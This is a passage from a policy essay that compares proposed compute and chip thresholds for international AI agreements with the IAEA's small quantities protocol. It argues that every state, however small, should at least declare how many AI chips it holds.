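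In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. An internal Commission note had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

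Parliament also approved a package of amendments to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). One amendment avoids duplication by letting regulators relax some duties for high-risk AI systems where other EU product law gives equal protection, and it involves no size limit. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which refers readers to the Omnibus, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

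### The designs compared

The table lists training and hardware limits separately where a design has both. Baker's figures are an assumption about what inspectors should detect, so having fewer chips does not exempt anyone.

| Design | What is counted | Applied to | What must still be declared below the line | How the line changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, cost estimate | 10,000 to 100,000 chips used for a year | All declared chips together | All cutting-edge AI chips in data centres and stores | No procedure given |
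| Scher and colleagues, training | FLOP: monitored above 10^22, banned above 10^24 | Each training run | Nothing about the run | Technical body's head for 30 days, then the United States and China |
| Scher and colleagues, hardware | Computing capacity or memory above that of 16 H100s | Each site or linked group of chips | No register entry, but possibly transfers of chips | Same as for training |
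| Koopmanschap and Barten | Left to each agreement | Each site or linked group of chips | Not specified | Expected to fall as training needs less compute |
| Belfield, training | 10^26 FLOP | Developer, for each training run | No advance notice, but safety tests before release | Meant to rise with the largest models |
| Belfield, hardware | Large quantities of the most advanced chips | Importing state | Each advanced chip, through the registry | Moves with each generation of chips |
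| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP in total | Developer, for each model | Public summary of training content; a copyright policy is also required | Commission, by delegated act; it can also designate single models |

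## Which lessons carry over to small AI developers and states

Researchers who design AI agreements often borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make the comparison. Critics usually object that the two technologies are too different, because AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, it is hard to detect, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, because finding out why a nuclear rule would fail for AI is also a lesson.

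The history of the small quantities protocol suggests six rules for exempting small AI developers and states. The rules are inferences from the IAEA's record. Several authors have proposed similar rules for AI, usually for other reasons, and are named beside the rules they support.

### A declaration from every holder

Mayhew and Pirnavskaia explain that the original small quantities protocol suspended both the initial report and inspections, so the IAEA could not verify that a state qualified. An AI agreement would repeat the mistake if it exempted small holders without requiring anything of them. Inspectors would have no records to distinguish a country with 200 AI chips from one with 20,000.

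The AI version of an initial report could be very short. Each state would report how many AI chips it has, even if the answer is zero, and who owns the larger groups, and inspectors would have the right to check. Scher and colleagues already want every state to provide a register of its large clusters. For developers, the equivalent is a statement of how much compute their largest training run used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to check them, so on this point AI regulation still resembles the 1974 text.

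A cheat can leave a site out of its declaration, and inspecting the declared sites will not reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the job of checking that declared computing is used as claimed from the job of checking that nobody has undeclared computing. A declaration makes the first job possible but gives inspectors only a starting point for the second.

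As with the revised protocol, though, a false written figure gives inspectors something to disprove. For AI, the evidence would mostly be sales records. If manufacturers had shipped 5,000 chips to a country that declared 300, inspectors would know to question that country.

Smuggling makes those records less reliable. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 a chip, the price Scher and colleagues give for an H100, that is roughly 5,000 chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* cites smuggling as one reason not to copy the IAEA, and adds that the handful of companies that now dominate chip production won't do so forever. Both points are fair, but the lesson still carries over, because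 they are reasons to collect declarations early, while sellers' records are still good enough to test them.

### Notice before construction starts

The original protocol required only six months' notice before nuclear material arrived at a new reactor, while the revised text requires notice when a state decides to build one.

Data centres take much less time to build than reactors. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows 12 months. In the four-month case, notice given six months before the chips arrived would come two months before construction began. A fixed notice period might therefore work better for AI than it did for reactors, but construction times may change, and a rule that starts from the decision to build does not depend on them.

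Early notice also matters less for inspecting chips than for inspecting reactors. Inspectors have to see some parts of a reactor during construction, but Baker and colleagues think some monitoring devices, such as network taps and power sensors, could be added to chips that are already running.

The harder problem is that a developer can exceed the limit without building anything, by renting chips or by buying an existing data centre and filling it with new chips. Developers should therefore have to give notice when they commit to buying, building or renting enough capacity to exceed the limit. This proposal is an inference, though the draft agreement's rules on chip transfers and larger training runs partly cover it. Those rules also require approval, whereas the IAEA had no power to refuse a reactor.

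### A margin below the main limit

The protocol's plutonium limit is an eighth of a significant quantity, which leaves a margin for mistakes and lies. Its natural uranium limit is a full significant quantity, which leaves no margin. An AI exemption can easily end up with a limit above the level that would be dangerous.

Suppose an agreement regulates training runs above 10^25 FLOP and exempts anyone with 1,000 AI chips or fewer. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, and runs all year, which is about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds:

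1,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 = about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The exempt developer would pass 10^25 FLOP after about nine and a half months without exceeding the chip limit. At the higher speed that Scher and colleagues assume, it would take less than four months.

The error comes from mixing two kinds of measure. The IAEA measures both its exemption limits and its significant quantities by weight, but a chip limit restricts how fast a developer can compute, while a FLOP limit restricts how much it computes in total. Comparing the two limits requires specifying how long the chips could run before somebody checks. The next table uses the same speed as the example.

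| Exempt chips | FLOP in one year | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 9.5 months |
| 800 | 1.0 × 10^25 | About a year |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 8 years |
| 16 | 2.0 × 10^23 | About 50 years |

With yearly checks, an exemption for 800 chips has no margin, like the one for natural uranium, while an exemption for 100 chips has roughly the same eightfold margin as the plutonium limit. Scher and colleagues measure chips by processing speed and memory rather than by number. This measure serves a similar purpose to the effective kilogram. Without it, each faster generation of chips would loosen the exemption.

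The need for some margin below the main limit carries over to AI, because an exemption that lets people do what the main rule regulates is a drafting error wherever that limit lies. But there is good reason not to copy the factor of eight. The 8 kg figure for plutonium started from an estimate of what a bomb needs, while nobody has shown that danger begins at 10^25.

### Adding up what partners hold

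Paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153 limits a country's total holdings, so a state can't qualify for an exemption by dividing its plutonium among several warehouses. Current AI rules and proposals mostly apply their thresholds to something smaller, such as a single model in the EU's rules or a single group of chips in the draft agreement.

Suppose ten companies, each with an exempt 1,000 chips, train one model together. Their 10,000 chips would perform 10^25 operations in 29 days and about 1.3 × 10^26 in a year. Each company would be within its exemption, but their combined chip count would equal the low end of Baker's range for a serious treaty violation.

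Training across several sites wastes some computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects that a government determined to cheat would accept the losses, and gives a 30% increase in cost as an example of what a state could easily afford. If the ten companies needed 30% more computing, they would take 38 days instead of 29 to reach the equivalent of 10^25. The paper also concludes that if people can pool small clusters, inspectors have to monitor those too.

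A larger margin helps, but exempt companies could still pool their chips. Ten companies with 100 chips each would have 1,000 between them, enough to pass 10^25 FLOP within a year. Ten states at the protocol's plutonium limit would together have 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity, but they would have to ship it to one place and report the exports. Companies can combine their chips over a network without moving them.

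The national total is the right figure for deciding whether to exempt a state, as it was in 1971. Using it for companies would be unfair, because a large country may have thousands of unrelated small laboratories. Counting a whole corporate group would stop one owner from claiming a separate exemption for each of ten subsidiaries, but it wouldn't affect ten independent partners. The draft agreement's definition of a group of chips would cover partners, because it doesn't depend on who owns the chips. The agreement would also limit the group's total memory, partly to make pooled training harder.

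Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists other ways to respond if pooled training improves. One is to lower the limit for unmonitored clusters, but he warns that this would make inspection more intrusive. Another is to have internet providers help spot unusual traffic, though he warns that capable adversaries might evade detection. The nuclear lesson carries over to AI, but counting by owner is not enough.

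### The falling compute requirement

The biggest difference between plutonium and compute is that the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes, while the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls every year because developers find better algorithms and training data. Even critics of the 8 kg benchmark asked only for an eightfold cut, nearly three decades after the estimate behind it. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, it drops eightfold in less than two years.

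Published estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly two to six times a year, from a 2024 study, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. The next table shows how much compute it would take, three years from now, to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today:

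compute needed = 10^25 ÷ (yearly fall)³

| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Compute needed after three years | Chips needed for a year-long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Epoch AI | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 99 |
| 3 times | Assumed by Scher and colleagues | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 29 |
| 6 times | High end for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 4 |
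| 10 times | Best guess of Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP | 1 |
| 50 times | High end for Epoch AI | 8.0 × 10^19 FLOP | 1, for about two days |

To keep covering models of the same ability, a regulator would have to lower a 10^25 limit to 3.7 × 10^23 after three years at the threefold rate, or to 4.6 × 10^22 at the sixfold rate. Exemptions for small clusters would have the same problem. After about 3.6 years at the threefold rate, or 2.2 years at the sixfold rate, sixteen chips running for a year could train a model that matches one of today's 10^25 models.

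These figures are much less certain than they look in a table. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured the fall directly and got estimates from two to 400 times a year, with a median of about ten, but it calls the method "quite unreliable". MIRI published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and also wrote the draft agreement, so the paper's high estimate supports MIRI's own case for strict limits. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so a few models can change the estimates a lot.

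Small developers may also benefit less than large ones from algorithmic progress, though this is disputed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. In its experiments, according to Epoch AI, a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, someone with 16 chips would gain less each year than the estimates for large models suggest.

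Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the rest, and that could help small developers a great deal. In distillation, for instance, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. An early example kept 97% of the original model's abilities while using 3% of its training compute. A small developer can do this only with access to a large model that somebody else has trained, so how much an exempt developer can achieve depends partly on what the big companies release.

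The compute needed for a given ability is falling, but the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate they would be 125 times as large after three years. A 10^25 run would then be tiny compared with the leaders' runs but would produce a much more capable model than it does today. Belfield's limit would therefore rise, while those in the draft agreement may have to fall. An agreement has to specify whether "small" means smaller than the leaders or too small to be dangerous, because the two thresholds will differ greatly within a few years.

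### Changing the limit after signature

The IAEA could correct the protocol only one state at a time, and the states it wrote to first took a median of about four years to agree. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall 81-fold in four years. An AI exemption that changed as slowly as the protocol would be out of date before most parties had agreed to update it.

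The draft agreement and the EU's AI Act both avoid this by letting a central body change the limit. The main argument against such powers, from Finke, is that governments may change their minds about AI quickly and are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little control. Small states have most reason to worry, because they have no vote under the draft, and a lower limit could subject an exempt country to inspections within a day. The nuclear precedent doesn't help much here, because the IAEA's Board can only raise the paragraph 37 limits, which relieves states of duties. AI limits would probably have to be lowered, and that would add duties.

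One compromise is to agree on a schedule at the start. The limit might fall by a factor of three every year unless the parties vote to hold it, and the technical body could depart from the schedule within a small range. Each state would then consent once to a path it knows in advance. Ansari notes that the EU's law has no such automatic formula. The schedule is an inference from the IAEA's difficulties, not a published proposal, and it would need regular review because estimates of the annual change range from twofold to 50-fold. Even so, the case for changing limits without each party's consent is stronger for AI than for uranium.

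A falling limit would eventually reach ordinary computers. Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. There would then be no small holders left to exempt, and a different kind of rule would be needed.

### Rented chips

A country with no AI chips can still be home to a company that trains large models in data centres abroad. This is normal in much of the world. Gomes cites a survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips used for AI. An agreement that exempted states based on the chips on their territory would therefore exempt most developers who rent abroad.

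The simplest answer is to put the duty on the companies that rent out the chips. Ansari rates this as practical now, because cloud providers already record the type of chip and the hours used to bill their customers. They could report any customer whose total approached the limit. The IAEA does something similar when it compares one country's reported exports with another's imports. Putting the duty on cloud providers also suits small states, because a few large companies would do most of the paperwork.

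However, a provider knows only about its own customers, so someone could stay below the limit by dividing the work among several providers or countries. To prevent this, providers would have to check who their customers are and share their totals with a common authority. A US executive order of October 2023 required identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025.

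### Copied models

A trained model is a file, and Barnett puts the largest openly released models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. An exempt holder with 16 chips could therefore use a model that it could not have trained.

Nuclear accounting works because material can't be in two places. When a state takes plutonium from a store, less is left there, and the loss adds to the material unaccounted for. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the owner's records still balance. Destruction is just as hard to prove. Barnett points out that a government could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to convince its rivals that it had.

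Small changes to a model also fall below size limits. Gomes notes that developers can remove a model's safeguards with a negligible amount of computing, far below the threshold for a significant modification under EU guidelines. No workable limit could be low enough to cover such changes.

Barnett wants governments to prevent anyone from training catastrophically dangerous models, because otherwise inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters that could run them. Gomes instead wants models to remain available, with safeguards built into the chips. Ansari's survey of the hardware suggests that Gomes's plan would take years. Chips that reliably count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to matter.

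The safety of an exemption for small holders depends on which models they can get. If a dangerous model leaks from a large laboratory, the number of chips in a small country is a poor measure of the risk there. The record of the small quantities protocol does not help with this problem, because plutonium, unlike a model, cannot be copied.

### No radiation to detect

IAEA inspectors can find traces of undeclared nuclear work by wiping surfaces, but a banned training run leaves no such residue on the chips. Inspectors would have to look for the electricity the chips use and the heat they give off while running.

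Those signals are ambiguous. Ansari explains that power use can reveal a large cluster but can't by itself distinguish AI training from climate modelling, for example, and that no published study has measured how often it would raise a false alarm. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

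Inspectors would therefore learn about past violations mainly from people and from records such as logs and invoices. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the most readily available methods, though they don't know how well either would work against a determined state. The baseline declaration is more valuable for AI than for uranium, because inspectors who arrive late at a data centre won't find physical traces like the dust that can remain at a nuclear site.

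### Paying for small states to comply

Many states with a small quantities protocol had nobody assigned to safeguards, which helps explain why they took years to answer the IAEA's letters. *Understanding States' Experience in Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023) describes the long effort by the IAEA and groups of states to train officials and persuade governments to accept agreements and replace old protocols. An AI agreement would need someone in each country to ask universities, companies and customs officers about chips, as safeguards officials ask hospitals about depleted uranium.

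Under the draft agreement, only members of its Executive Council pay into the regular budget, so a small state would owe the organisation nothing. It would still have to fund its own officials, but a modest grant could cover that in a country with a few hundred chips.

The IAEA's experience suggests that assistance helps states keep promises more than it persuades them to make new ones, so money is only part of the answer.

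Access to computing might be more persuasive, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering it to states that join. Gomes thinks subsidised access to monitored data centres would keep more developers where auditors can check their work. Such an offer would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain on nuclear trade. Nobody has tried it for AI on that scale, so it is unknown whether it would work.

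### The case for generous exemptions

The lessons so far support tighter exemptions, but there are also good reasons for generous ones, such as getting more states to join. A small country with hardly any AI industry gets little from an agreement that sends inspectors to its universities, so it may stay out. The small quantities protocol made safeguards agreements easier to accept, and about 100 states have some version of it.

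ICT4Peace (2026) argues that states should agree on binding global rules only for extreme risks that cross borders, and only for AI systems above a threshold of compute and ability. Its model is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments set common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system and left other banks to national regulators.

Cost is another reason to exempt small developers and states. According to data that Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in large clusters, and China has about 15%. Inspectors who visited only those two countries would cover about nine-tenths of that capacity. Baker and colleagues limit their verification plans to uses of thousands of chips over several months. They see this limit as a protection, because inspection can expose trade secrets, slow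 innovation and give too much power to whoever runs it.

The fairness argument may matter most to governments with little computing power. They didn't create the risk, and their developers often depend on openly released models because they can't train their own. Gomes warns that strict limits without an alternative would push these developers towards smugglers and unregulated providers, so regulators would know less than before. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of nuclear technology, is a precedent. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

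These are strong arguments against making small holders apply for licences, test every model or receive regular inspections, but weak arguments against asking them to report once a year how many chips they have. Such a report costs little, doesn't stop anybody from training a model, and applies to rich and poor countries alike. The IAEA's Board made much the same choice in 2005, when it kept the exemption from routine inspections but brought back the initial report. Likewise, small banks not covered by the global standards still have to send their accounts to a national regulator.

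The nine-tenths figure is also less reassuring than it sounds. Barnett stresses that the absolute number of untracked chips matters, not their share of the total. Exempting only 1% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips would still exempt about 200,000, twenty times the low end of Baker's range for a serious violation. These chips would be much less dangerous scattered among thousands of owners than under one government's control, but without declarations inspectors couldn't tell which was the case.

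Scher and colleagues mention a way to start with generous exemptions and tighten them later. Governments would start monitoring data centres with more than 100,000 chips within ten days, then those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days, and so on down. Small holders would have no duties until inspectors were ready for them. This would give a state planning to cheat longer to hide its chips, which is another reason to collect declarations from everyone on the first day, even if inspections come later.
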